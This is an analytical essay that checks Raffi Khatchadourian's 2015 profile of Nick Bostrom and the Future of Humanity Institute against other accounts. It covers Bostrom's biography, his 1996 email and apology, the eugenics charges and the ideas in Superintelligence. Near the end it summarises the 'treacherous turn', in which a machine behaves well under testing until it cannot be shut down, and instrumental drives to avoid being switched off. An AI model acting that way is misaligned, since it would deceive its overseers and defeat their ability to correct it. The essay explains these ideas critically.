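# Raffi Khatchadourian's Portrait of Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

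## The 2015 article and the accounts it can be checked against

*The Doomsday Invention*, by Raffi Khatchadourian (2015), is a long profile of the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research group he directed at Oxford University. The New Yorker published it in the issue of 23 November 2015, about a year after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a best-seller. Bostrom, then forty-two, had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, with money from the technology author and entrepreneur James Martin. The institute lasted until April 2024. Bostrom's *CV* lists earlier books including *Anthropic Bias* (2002), on the distortions that arise because evidence always needs an observer to collect it, and two edited volumes, one on global catastrophes and one on human enhancement.

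Superintelligence, the subject of the book and much of the profile, means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom thinks it might arrive suddenly through an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. People would then face what he calls the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligent machine does what they intend. He counts failure to solve it among the existential risks, his term for risks that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

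Khatchadourian also assumes that readers know something about transhumanism and effective altruism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Bostrom joined them in the 1990s, partly through the email list of the Extropians, who were libertarian transhumanists. Effective altruism came later. Its adherents use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and some shared offices with FHI when Khatchadourian visited.

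Khatchadourian had been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 2008. EVN Media Fest's speaker biography, *Raffi Khatchadourian*, lists his subjects as science, art, politics, foreign affairs and national security. He has been a finalist for a National Magazine Award three times, twice for profile writing, according to the Safina Center's *2023 projects*, and one of the nominated pieces was a portrait of an al-Qaeda propagandist. The Bostrom profile ran in the magazine's annual Tech Issue with its first interactive illustration, according to *The New Yorker*, the design studio HunterGatherer's page on its artwork for the piece.

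### How the profile is built

The first of the three parts, "Omens", opens with the success of *Superintelligence* and many AI researchers' scorn for its argument. It then moves to FHI's offices, where Khatchadourian waits for Bostrom, the director, who arrives at two in the afternoon, before turning to Bostrom's youth, the Extropians and his reasoning about extinction. The second part, "The Machines", begins without Bostrom, tracing the history of AI from 1955, when four men proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College and hoped for a significant advance that summer. It returns to Bostrom with the writing of his book and the quarrel over how soon a superintelligent machine might exist. The third part, "Mission Control", goes back to Oxford and ends in London, among AI professionals.

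Throughout the article, Khatchadourian traces how transhumanists and AI scientists slowly came into contact. In the mid-2000s, as he tells it, the scientists wanted devices that worked, while the transhumanists asked what such devices would eventually do to the world. He uses two meetings to show the change. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist whom the main American association of AI researchers had elected president in 2007, convened the first at Asilomar in California. Most of the researchers there doubted the intelligence explosion. In their report, they called for more technical work before anyone could judge the dangers, and hinted at a worry that the meeting rested on "a perception of urgency", which the transhumanists had largely created.

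The physicist Max Tegmark hosted the second meeting, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, for the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risk. AI practitioners met with legal scholars and people who worried about AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. This time many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research, and academics applied for the money.

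Between the meetings, deep learning had transformed the field. Google's neural network now mislabelled 4.8 per cent of the photographs in a standard test, compared with five per cent for people. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought, had a system that learned to play Atari games, some at a superhuman level. It failed at anything that required long-range planning or knowledge of the world. In Bostrom's own poll of AI researchers, the median answer was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050.

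The profile builds suspense around whether AI researchers will take Bostrom seriously, which is fair for 2015, since the letter and the money were real. That focus makes the researchers' opinions of him matter most. Khatchadourian gives the philosophers one sentence, in which he writes that Peter Singer and Derek Parfit had received *Superintelligence* as a work of importance. The profile quotes neither man. Parfit also had a personal connection to Bostrom. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that Bostrom lodged in Parfit's Oxford house in FHI's early days, had the master bedroom and collected the rent from the other lodgers.

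### What the reporting rests on

Khatchadourian spent time at FHI in 2015, apparently over several days. He followed Bostrom to the market and into the kitchen, looked around his office, and talked to him at length. Other people at the institute were less forthcoming. On his first visit, while waiting in the hallway, he asked a philosopher at a whiteboard what he was working on. The philosopher replied irritably with one sentence about "planning" in AI, and Khatchadourian left him alone.

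When Khatchadourian asked to sit in on a discussion, Bostrom seemed reluctant and spoke of "information hazard", meaning the harm that knowledge can do when it spreads. Khatchadourian could not tell whether Bostrom feared that talk of engineered pathogens might give criminals ideas or simply did not want a stranger in the room. He eventually watched one session, in which half a dozen staff discussed whether a catastrophe well short of extinction, such as a continent-wide famine, could set off a chain of political events that ended in extinction. If it could, catastrophic risks might deserve to be taken as seriously as existential ones. Bostrom organised the problem on a whiteboard with visible pleasure.

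That meeting is good evidence of how Bostrom behaves when working on a problem. It is weak evidence of how the institute worked, because it was only one meeting, and Bostrom, as director, had agreed to let a reporter watch it. For the rest, Khatchadourian depended on what Bostrom and his colleagues told him.

Khatchadourian's reporting from London is more reliable, because there he could watch Bostrom among people who owed Bostrom nothing. At the Royal Society, Bostrom addressed a hall full of AI researchers, and one of them objected that people cannot control even basic computer worms. Afterwards Khatchadourian found Bostrom talking with Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, about why Hinton continued research whose uses he feared. Khatchadourian wrote down the exchange as a witness, so his account does not depend on anyone's recollection. The profile ends with a walk round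 St James's Park, on which Bostrom speculated about minds far larger than human ones.

At least eleven scientists and technologists from outside FHI also talked to Khatchadourian, some on Bostrom's side and some against, but their subject was AI and very little of what they said concerned Bostrom as a person. On that, the named witnesses are few:

- Bostrom himself.
- Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and former Extropian on FHI's staff.
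- Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with both FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Daniel Hill, a British philosopher who made friends with Bostrom when both were graduate students in London.

An unnamed young employee also jokes about the noise of Bostrom's blender. Apart from Bostrom, the named witnesses are an old friend and two men he had hired.

The article quotes no representative of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the department to which FHI belonged, and no former member of staff. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's doctoral advisers respected him, found his work baffling and rarely agreed with its conclusions, but he quotes none of them. The only source for the years in Sweden is Bostrom himself, who sent a photograph of a painting he had made as a teenager and his own English synopsis of a Swedish poem. These omissions would not have mattered to a reader in 2015 who wanted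 to know about superintelligence, but the absence of the faculty and former staff is a significant gap for anyone who wants to understand why FHI closed.

### The other accounts

Other writers covered Bostrom and the institute before and after the profile. *Omens* (Andersen, 2013), published in the online magazine Aeon nearly three years before the profile, describes a visit to Bostrom. Khatchadourian later gave the first part of his profile the same title. In 2016, Tim Adams interviewed Bostrom for the Observer, and *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016) reported an interview with him for the Financial Times. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's final report, written when it closed. The journalist Ough devoted a chapter of his book to the institute's rise and fall.

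| Date | Author and outlet | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Andersen, Aeon | A week with Bostrom in Oxford; talks with two FHI researchers | Outside journalist, writing before the profile |
| 2016 | Tim Adams, the Observer | Interview with Bostrom | Outside journalist, writing after the profile |
| 2016 | Thornhill, Financial Times | Visit to FHI; interview with Bostrom; an unnamed Oxford sceptic | Outside journalist, writing after the profile |
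| 2024 | Sandberg, FHI's final report | On the staff from January 2006 to the closure | Insider, and a source for the profile |
| 2025 | Ough, book chapter | Visit in 2015; later interviews with Bostrom, staff and critics | Outside journalist who takes some details from the profile and from Sandberg |

Some of these accounts share a source, so the number that agree doesn't show how well a claim is supported. Andersen, Khatchadourian and Ough all tell how the teenage Bostrom found a book of German philosophy in a library, and Thornhill mentions an "intellectual awakening" in his mid-teens, but every version comes from Bostrom. He told the story consistently to Andersen in 2012 and later to Khatchadourian, whose version adds a forest clearing. Ough took it from Khatchadourian's profile, which he quotes and cites.

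The lamps in Bostrom's office are a more trivial but clearer case. Khatchadourian counted fourteen, and Ough takes the figure from him, joking in a footnote that it is certified by The New Yorker. Thornhill visited the office himself on a sunny day, found it brilliantly lit by floor lamps, and thought it looked like an Ikea showroom. He therefore confirms the excess of light, but the exact number still depends on Khatchadourian. Ough also quotes the phrase about Parfit and a "work of importance", most likely from the profile too. If so, Parfit's good opinion of the book has only one published source among these accounts.

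Sandberg's influence is harder to allow for because he had a part in all three accounts. Khatchadourian quotes him, Ough interviewed him and cites his report, and the report gives his own perspective on an institute where he worked for eighteen years. Other former members contributed to the report, but Sandberg writes in his preamble that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Where the three accounts agree about life at FHI, he may be the source for all of them.

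The story of FHI's logo, however, shows that Sandberg was not copying from the magazine. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that a designer had produced a blurry human figure, that someone at the office said it looked like a toilet sign, and that he himself then "mucked around" and came up with a black diamond, which he linked to the monolith in the film *2001*. Sandberg names the critic, the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, and says that the institute had already used the figure briefly. In his version, Bostrom noticed the diamond on a ski trip, where it marks the expert slopes. The discrepancy is harmless and even reassuring, because the two men seem to be remembering the same episode separately, which means the final report can serve as a real check on such points.

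Ough had wider access than anyone else. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and several former members of staff, including Carla Cremer, who thinks that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality. Bostrom now hosts the 2025 chapter on his own website, with Ough's permission, much as FHI had advertised Andersen's essay on its site. He presumably finds the chapter fair enough, but nothing suggests that he influenced it, and the text he hosts includes Cremer's description of his leadership as autocratic. Ough could not get the university's side of its quarrel with FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the philosophy faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and Oxford answered a detailed set of questions with the statement it had already issued. The 2015 article has no comment from the faculty either.

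The two visiting journalists' accounts are short but useful for checking the profile. Bostrom was still writing when he told Andersen that a chapter on AI had outgrown a planned book on existential risks, so that part of the story cannot be an embellishment prompted by the success of *Superintelligence*. Thornhill found an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and disagreed with him, a kind of source Khatchadourian does not quote. The academic, who declined to be named, would not have put runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest existential threats.

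### How the profile was received

People around Bostrom liked the profile. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website on 17 November, six days before the date on the magazine. She had an interest in praising it, because Bostrom sat on the institute's scientific advisory board and, as she noted with pleasure, the article quoted Tegmark. An acquaintance who often ran into Bostrom at SciFoo, a gathering of scientists and technologists, thought the profile long but very well done, and was surprised only by Bostrom's dislike of science fiction.

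More than eight years after the article appeared, it was still the overview of the institute that came to Sandberg's mind when he wrote a footnote on popular writing about FHI, though he misspelled Khatchadourian's name. Sandberg is quoted in the article, and he doesn't complain about it in the footnote. A copy saved from The New Yorker's website in April 2020 has no correction note.

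## Bostrom's education and transhumanism up to 2005

Khatchadourian describes Bostrom as a bright boy who hated school in Helsingborg, on the southern coast of Sweden. At about sixteen, Bostrom found a library anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy that included works by Nietzsche and Schopenhauer. He decided that he had wasted his life so far, followed up the anthology's citations, and branched out into art, literature and science. He did his last year of school at home, completing a set of special exams in ten weeks. By his own account, he became "quite fanatical" and drifted away from his old friends.

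Bostrom is the only source for this account, and Thornhill hints at the problem when he writes that Bostrom "claims" to have been bored at school. The only object from the period is a painting, *The First Day*, which shows a hawk soaring below a radiant sun. Bostrom sent Khatchadourian a photograph of it, and the painting's date also comes from Bostrom. He started university in 1992, at about nineteen, which is equally consistent with his account and with an ordinary school career.

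### Degrees in Sweden and London

From 1992 the evidence is better. Bostrom, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, gives these stages up to the founding of FHI:

| Years | University | Study or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | Gothenburg | BA in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence |
| 1994–1996 | Stockholm | MA in philosophy and in physics |
| 1996 | King's College London | Astrophysics and general relativity; MSc thesis in computational neuroscience |
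| 1996–2000 | London School of Economics (LSE) | PhD in philosophy |
| 2000–2002 | Yale | Lecturer |
| 2003–2005 | Oxford | British Academy postdoctoral fellow |

A CV is also self-reported, but universities keep records of degrees and posts, so anyone could expose a false entry. Khatchadourian's account of Bostrom's student years covers only Stockholm and the LSE. The omission of Gothenburg matters mainly because Bostrom studied AI there. Khatchadourian presents *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas that Bostrom met when he became a transhumanist, yet Bostrom had studied AI about two years before he joined the Extropians' email list. The transhumanists therefore did not introduce him to the subject, though they may have persuaded him that machines would overtake people.

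In Stockholm, Bostrom studied W. V. Quine, an American philosopher who argued that incompatible translations of a language can fit all the evidence about its speakers equally well. Bostrom published a paper on this thesis in 2005, which confirms his interest in Quine. Bostrom is the only source for the story that his adviser scribbled "not clear" all over his papers and gave almost no other feedback.

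Bostrom wrote the poem "Requiem" in 1995 as a farewell to his earlier self. In his summary, a brave general oversleeps, finds that his troops have left and gallops after them, until a jet flies overhead and he realises that courage is no match for machines. Khatchadourian takes the poem to mean that Bostrom had begun to think the heroic philosophy of his youth outdated.

A paper from Bostrom's time at the LSE is firmer evidence of the change. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", Bostrom (1997) proposed "a new type of philosophy, a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He told Khatchadourian much the same eighteen years later. He compared ordinary philosophers to people digging a subway tunnel with shovels the day before a giant bulldozer arrives, and said they might do better to put up a signpost for the bulldozer, by which he meant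 superintelligent minds. The 1997 paper shows that he had this ambition before he was famous.

Khatchadourian also writes that Bostrom took up stand-up comedy in London to become a better communicator, and Thornhill reports the comedy as fact too. Ough treats it as office legend and mentions a rumour of surviving footage that few, if any, of the staff ever saw. None of the three quotes anyone who saw Bostrom perform, but Bostrom writes in his CV that he "dabbled in stand-up comedy on the London circuit", a modest claim that is probably true.

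### The Doomsday Argument

Bostrom's doctorate centred on the Doomsday Argument, which Khatchadourian describes in half a sentence. The argument uses a person's place in the order of human births to draw a conclusion about how many people will ever live.

Suppose that there are only two possibilities. Either humanity dies out after 200 billion births, or it carries on to 20 trillion, a hundred times as many. Suppose too that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the like gives the early end a probability of 5 per cent. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 100-billionth human. If that person can reason like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having exactly that place is 1 in 200 billion if the end comes early and 1 in 20 trillion if it comes late. The first chance is a hundred times the second. Bayes's theorem,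 the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new probability of an early end:

(0.05 × 100) ÷ (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 5 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 0.84

The probability has risen from 5 to 84 per cent without any new information about wars or asteroids.

Most objections concern the random draw, which Bostrom calls the Self-Sampling Assumption. The assumption does not settle who belongs in the draw, and the figures change if early hominids or future minds running on computers count. Another objection is that a person's existence is evidence for a large total population, because a larger population offers more chances to exist. Someone who accepts this must first multiply the odds of a late end relative to an early one by a hundred. This exactly cancels the correction from the random draw, so the probability of an early end returns to 5 per cent.

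Bostrom rejects this second objection because the same reasoning could make a philosopher almost certain, by thought alone, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers. But in *Anthropic Bias*, the book based on his dissertation, he also judges the Doomsday Argument inconclusive, because it depends on choosing a particular group of observers and no one is compelled to choose that group.

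Khatchadourian cites the dissertation as a sign that the line between Bostrom's academic work and his activism had blurred, but it is a poor example. Bostrom published articles on the argument in *Mind*, *Synthese* and *Philosophical Quarterly*, all established philosophy journals, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick chose the dissertation for a series of outstanding ones. The work may have baffled his advisers, as Khatchadourian writes, but other philosophers treated it as a normal contribution to the theory of probability.

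### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) describes the movement he had joined. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order". More later replaced the last of these, which gave the movement its libertarian flavour, with "open society". The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list was probably more important, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there.

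Bostrom is writing the history of a movement he belongs to, and he chooses its ancestors with some care. He devotes a paragraph to Nietzsche, whom he had read with excitement in 1989, and explains that the "overman" was about personal growth and high culture in exceptional people and had nothing to do with technology. He finds that transhumanism has at least as much in common with the English liberal John Stuart Mill.

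Khatchadourian dates Bostrom's arrival on the list to 1996, and the list's archive supports that date. In *Re: >H Dilettantism*, a post of 19 August, Bostrom (1996) seems to argue with himself, complaining that members make strong claims about subjects in which they have no degree and then replying that a mailing list is not an academic journal.

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which Bostrom founded with the British philosopher David Pearce, suggests that the first side won. Khatchadourian dates the founding to 1997, a year after Bostrom found the list, and Bostrom's CV gives the same year. Ough gives 1998, even though the source cited is the CV. The best evidence is *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* (Bostrom, 1998), sent out on 2 February 1998. In it, Bostrom refers to earlier discussions, says that the organisers are now ready to make an unofficial announcement,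 and includes a mission statement that gives the founding year as 1998. In his 2005 history he again wrote "early 1998". The association therefore dates from 1998, and planning probably began in 1997.

Khatchadourian describes the WTA as more academic than the Extropians. The WTA's mission statement supports this description, as it gives the group's aim as turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom wrote most of the WTA's list of frequently asked questions. More than fifty people commented on the drafts, and Pearce, More and Sandberg contributed substantially.

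In his note to *World Transhumanism*, an interview for his programme Changesurfer Radio, James Hughes (2000) describes Bostrom as one of the association's founders and coordinators, then doing research at Yale. This gives the CV some outside support on both the role and the university, although Hughes was a fellow transhumanist and so a friendly source. His note does not give a founding date.

### The longing for immortality

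Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's longing for immortality "can be seen throughout" his more than one hundred articles. He cites Daniel Hill, a friend of Bostrom's from graduate school, who traces Bostrom's interest in science to a desire to live forever. He also describes an ankle band he noticed on Bostrom at the Royal Society, engraved with contact details for Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona. Bostrom pays Alcor to store his body in liquid nitrogen after his death, in the hope that future technology can revive him or upload his mind to a computer. Two colleagues from FHI signed up when he did.

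Two of the articles fit the claim well. The dragon in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) stands for ageing. A kingdom has fed its people to the dragon for so long that many of its thinkers defend the practice. Engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, and the king grieves that they did not start sooner. "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is an appeal from a happy future being to people today, and Khatchadourian quotes its call to "turn your biggest gun on aging". The letter also calls for better minds and greater happiness.

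The claim is weaker elsewhere. Bostrom's CV lists fifty-seven items under journal papers, and at most three are chiefly about ageing or death: the fable, the letter and a survey of arguments about life extension. Far more concern probability, the ethics of enhancement, AI or risks to humanity as a whole. A wish for eternal life is hard to see in his papers on Quine or on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes after someone has predicted the choice. His popular articles, with titles such as "Against Ageing" and "Who Wants to Live Forever?", fit Khatchadourian's claim better.

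The papers on extinction are more ambiguous. Bostrom's argument in them depends on the vast number of people who might live in the future, not on his own survival. But he hopes that someone will revive him in a later century, which also gives him a personal reason to want civilisation to last. Hill may therefore be right about the motive, even though Khatchadourian exaggerates how often it appears in Bostrom's work.

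### The email of August 1996

Khatchadourian calls the Extropians' discussions "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking" and quotes Sandberg, who likens them to the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. Khatchadourian mentions no offensive posts. Bostrom was franker in his 2005 history, where he said the quality of such lists was varied, "putting it mildly".

In August 1996, members were discussing offensive styles of communication. Bostrom, then twenty-three, wrote that he had always liked uncompromisingly objective speech, and that a correct statement appealed to him more if it was repugnant. His example was a sentence asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true because, from what he had read, black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general. He denied disliking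 black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly, but said most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur.

In the archived copy of the message, *Re: Offending People's Minds*, Bostrom concludes that it is laudable to accustom people to offensive truths, but warns that anyone who does so may suffer for it.

Other members objected at the time. Sarah Marr (1996), replying under the same heading, asked how speech could be uncompromisingly objective if it was also meant to arouse repugnance. Her reply is dated 23 August, a day before the message it quotes, so one of the dates is wrong. When another member suggested a dry technical vocabulary, Bostrom answered on 26 August that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still explaining that the sentence did not refer to all black people.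 Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Re: Offending people's minds*, told him that he would run into trouble if he insisted on wording that others could easily misunderstand.

The email caused trouble twenty-six years later, in 2022, when the philosopher Émile Torres came across it. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had become one of its fiercest critics. According to Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), one participant in the old thread confirmed that the email was real. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom.

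Bostrom then published the text himself in *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023. Ough writes that Sandberg posted the document to Twitter that same day, but *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates Sandberg's link to 11 January.

Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting" email, called the slur repulsive and said he had apologised within twenty-four hours of sending it. Ough, too, gives this early apology only as Bostrom's account. Bostrom also wrote that the email did not represent his views "then or now". The "then" is hard to accept, because he had written in 1996 that he thought the sentence true and was still defending it a week later. He may well have apologised for the slur in between, but that would not mean he had given up the claim.

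Describing his present views, Bostrom condemned unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, which he said sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave that debate to others.

That answer drew much of the criticism. Torres took it as a sign that Bostrom still believed the original claim, and thought the whole statement was more about public relations than remorse. Some effective altruists agreed. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it terribly written and said it read like damage control by someone who might still hold the view to some degree. A former member of FHI's staff told Ough it was "insensitive". Bostrom had every reason to say plainly that the 1996 claim was false, and the critics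 are right that he never did, but this does not prove that he still believed it.

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, which kept him from running FHI. Ough reports that in August 2023 a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views. It also judged his apology sincere, and he returned to work. Bostrom has added a longer extract from the finding, dated 10 August, to the apology on his website. He chose the extract, so it shows the verdict but little of the reasoning.

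### The charge of eugenics

More broadly, Torres charges that transhumanism and longtermism continue eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children and that led to forced sterilisation. Torres quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who has called longtermism "eugenics under a different name". In April 2024 the two published a paper in the journal *First Monday*. According to Longterm Wiki's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related movements share eugenic roots.

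Critics also cite Bostrom's published work. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he discussed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and so make the species less intelligent. Torres thinks the term echoes twentieth-century eugenicists and suspects a racial meaning, because white people had lower birth rates than other groups at the time. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* also noted that critics had called this concern eugenicist. Torres also cites a 2014 paper in which Bostrom and a co-author considered selecting embryos for intelligence over repeated rounds, with possible gains of up to 130 IQ points.

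The 2002 passage is less alarming when read in full. Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had risen sharply over the previous century, and he thought genetic evolution was far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. He did not mention race. The embryo paper is harder to separate from eugenics in the broad sense, because it is about selecting embryos to make future people more intelligent.

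Bostrom replied in 2023 that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and he condemned the atrocities committed in its name. He acknowledged that some bioethicists also apply the word to genetic screening by parents undergoing IVF. He favours wide parental choice in such matters, including some uses beyond preventing disease. The WTA's list of questions contains an older reply, in which transhumanists condemn the coercion of the earlier eugenics programmes and reject their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres quotes this passage too, but thinks the movement's conduct contradicts it.

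Much of the dispute is about what makes eugenics wrong. If the problem is coercion and racial hierarchy, the objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's published proposals, because he would leave the decision to parents. People who object to breeding for intelligence at all will find that aim in his work, whoever makes the choice. The accusation of racism is based mainly on the 1996 email and on what he declined to say in 2023.

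### Whether a reporter could have found the email in 2015

The Extropians' first list was private, and Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, recalled that members needed the writer's permission to forward a post. But on 3 August 1996 Max More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told members that a public web archive of the current list had started a couple of weeks earlier. Bostrom sent his email about three weeks later, so it went into the public archive. According to a note on the surviving copy, software generated the page on 1 November 2002, so the text survived for at least six years after the original discussion.

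The page was probably online in 2015, though none of this proves it, and if it wasn't, someone could have obtained a copy from a former member. Khatchadourian knew that Bostrom had been active on the list in 1996, and he knew the name Niklas, which Bostrom used to sign the email, so he could have found the email by searching the archive for that name. But he would have needed a reason to read through a student's posts from nineteen years before, and no other journalist published the email until 2023 either. For his description of the list, he turned to Sandberg, who had enjoyed it.

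## Superintelligence and the article's account of it

When the AI researchers met at Asilomar, Bostrom was working on a large book about existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. According to Khatchadourian, many of these dangers came to seem less pressing while the chapter on AI kept growing, until Bostrom pasted it into a new file. Sandberg dates the start to 2009 and also recalls the chapter "getting out of hand". Both may have heard the story from Bostrom, but the AI book existed by January 2011, when FHI gave an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to people attending its conference. Oxford University Press published it in 2014.

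In the profile, Bostrom seems to write *Superintelligence* alone, but Sandberg describes a study group at FHI that discussed the work in progress and produced its own papers. The institute also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, while Bostrom was writing.

### Whose ideas they were

Khatchadourian judges that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is "not intended as a treatise of deep originality". He thinks Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a hostile talk that borrows the book's title, similarly describes the book as one that "synthesizes the alarmist view of AI".

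The earliest thinker the account draws on is I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Khatchadourian quotes the passage at length. Horvitz, who had known Good, told him that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked".

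Bostrom also owes a great deal to Eliezer Yudkowsky, which readers could not learn from the profile. Khatchadourian never names Yudkowsky, mentioning him only as the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a former Extropian who wrote about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and Bostrom's website lists a paper on the ethics of AI that the two wrote together. At least two parts of *Superintelligence* come directly from Yudkowsky. One is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. The other is the comparison of the village idiot with Einstein, which Bostrom quotes with credit in the book but Khatchadourian presents as something Bostrom "once sketched out".

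Khatchadourian's judgement about where the book's main ideas came from is fair, but some of them were Bostrom's own, and he had been contributing them since the 1990s. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), published eleven years before the book, defined superintelligence and argued that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations because it might become too powerful to stop. It also contains his best-known illustration, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, which Khatchadourian never mentions.

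### The argument in the book and in the profile

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to protect and advise them. They go looking for an owl egg and put off the question of taming until they have one. A few birds stay behind and try to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, which is close to how Bostrom saw his own field. Khatchadourian ends his summary with Bostrom's remark that nobody knows how the story ends. In the book, Bostrom continues the sentence with a dedication to Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow who objected to the plan, and to his followers.

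After the fable, Bostrom sets out several routes to superintelligence, among them AI, the copying of a brain into software and the biological improvement of people. He then asks how quickly a machine would move beyond human level, and answers with a ratio:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. One project might then get so far ahead that it could decide the world's future. If each improvement is much harder than the last, the growth peters out, and nobody has measured recalcitrance.

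Bostrom uses the example of a village idiot to explain why an intelligence explosion might come with little warning. Researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and find that genius was only a small step further, because the two human brains are almost identical. Khatchadourian explains this clearly, but he treats it as an alternative to the intelligence explosion. The comparison is weaker for machines that do not copy the brain. AI systems have since surpassed people at some tasks long before others, so there was no single moment at which they passed the village idiot's level.

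Khatchadourian leaves out the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Khatchadourian writes only that an AI need not have human emotions or social awareness and would probably be "rigidly fixated" on its goals. His readers might well ask why such a clever machine wouldn't see that its goal was stupid. Bostrom answers that a machine could understand what people think of its goal and still have no motive to change it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This narrow definition lets the thesis avoid an objection from philosophers who believe that a fully rational being would want to do what is right. It also limits what the thesis can show, since a machine with a bizarre goal may be possible without being the likely result of training on human behaviour.

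Khatchadourian does better with instrumental goals, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had developed before Bostrom. Whatever a machine's final goal is, it will usually achieve it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Khatchadourian's example is a program whose only goal is to win a game and which gives people as little thought as people give ants. In his case that disaster is the default, Bostrom needs orthogonality to explain why cleverness would not make a machine kind and instrumental goals to explain why an indifferent machine would still get in people's way.

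The profile also leaves out what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A machine with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well while people could still shut it down, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Khatchadourian instead explains why superintelligent machines would be hard to control by pointing to the "nearly divine" abilities Bostrom attributes to them, which makes the problem sound more fantastic than it is.

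Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's doubts about an "oracle" that only answers questions, and writes that no one has a coherent way to make a machine respect ethical norms. That was true, but Bostrom spends two chapters on the problem. In the first he compares ways of getting values into a machine, such as letting the machine learn them or writing them out as rules, which he thinks is hopeless for anything as vague as happiness. In the second he asks who should choose the values, and considers Yudkowsky's proposal at length. By leaving these chapters out, the article makes Bostrom look more like someone who only raises the alarm.

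### The sum about extinction

Khatchadourian uses a calculation to illustrate Bostrom's concern with extinction. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will thrive across the cosmos. On that assumption, he writes, cutting the risk of extinction by as little as a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would do as much good as saving a billion people alive today, a hundred billion times over.

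These figures do not fit together. A trillion is 10¹², 1 per cent is 10⁻², and a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻²⁰:

10¹² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is one ten-billionth of a life. A hundred billion times a billion lives is 10²⁰ lives, and the calculation would have to start with 10⁴² minds to reach that total.

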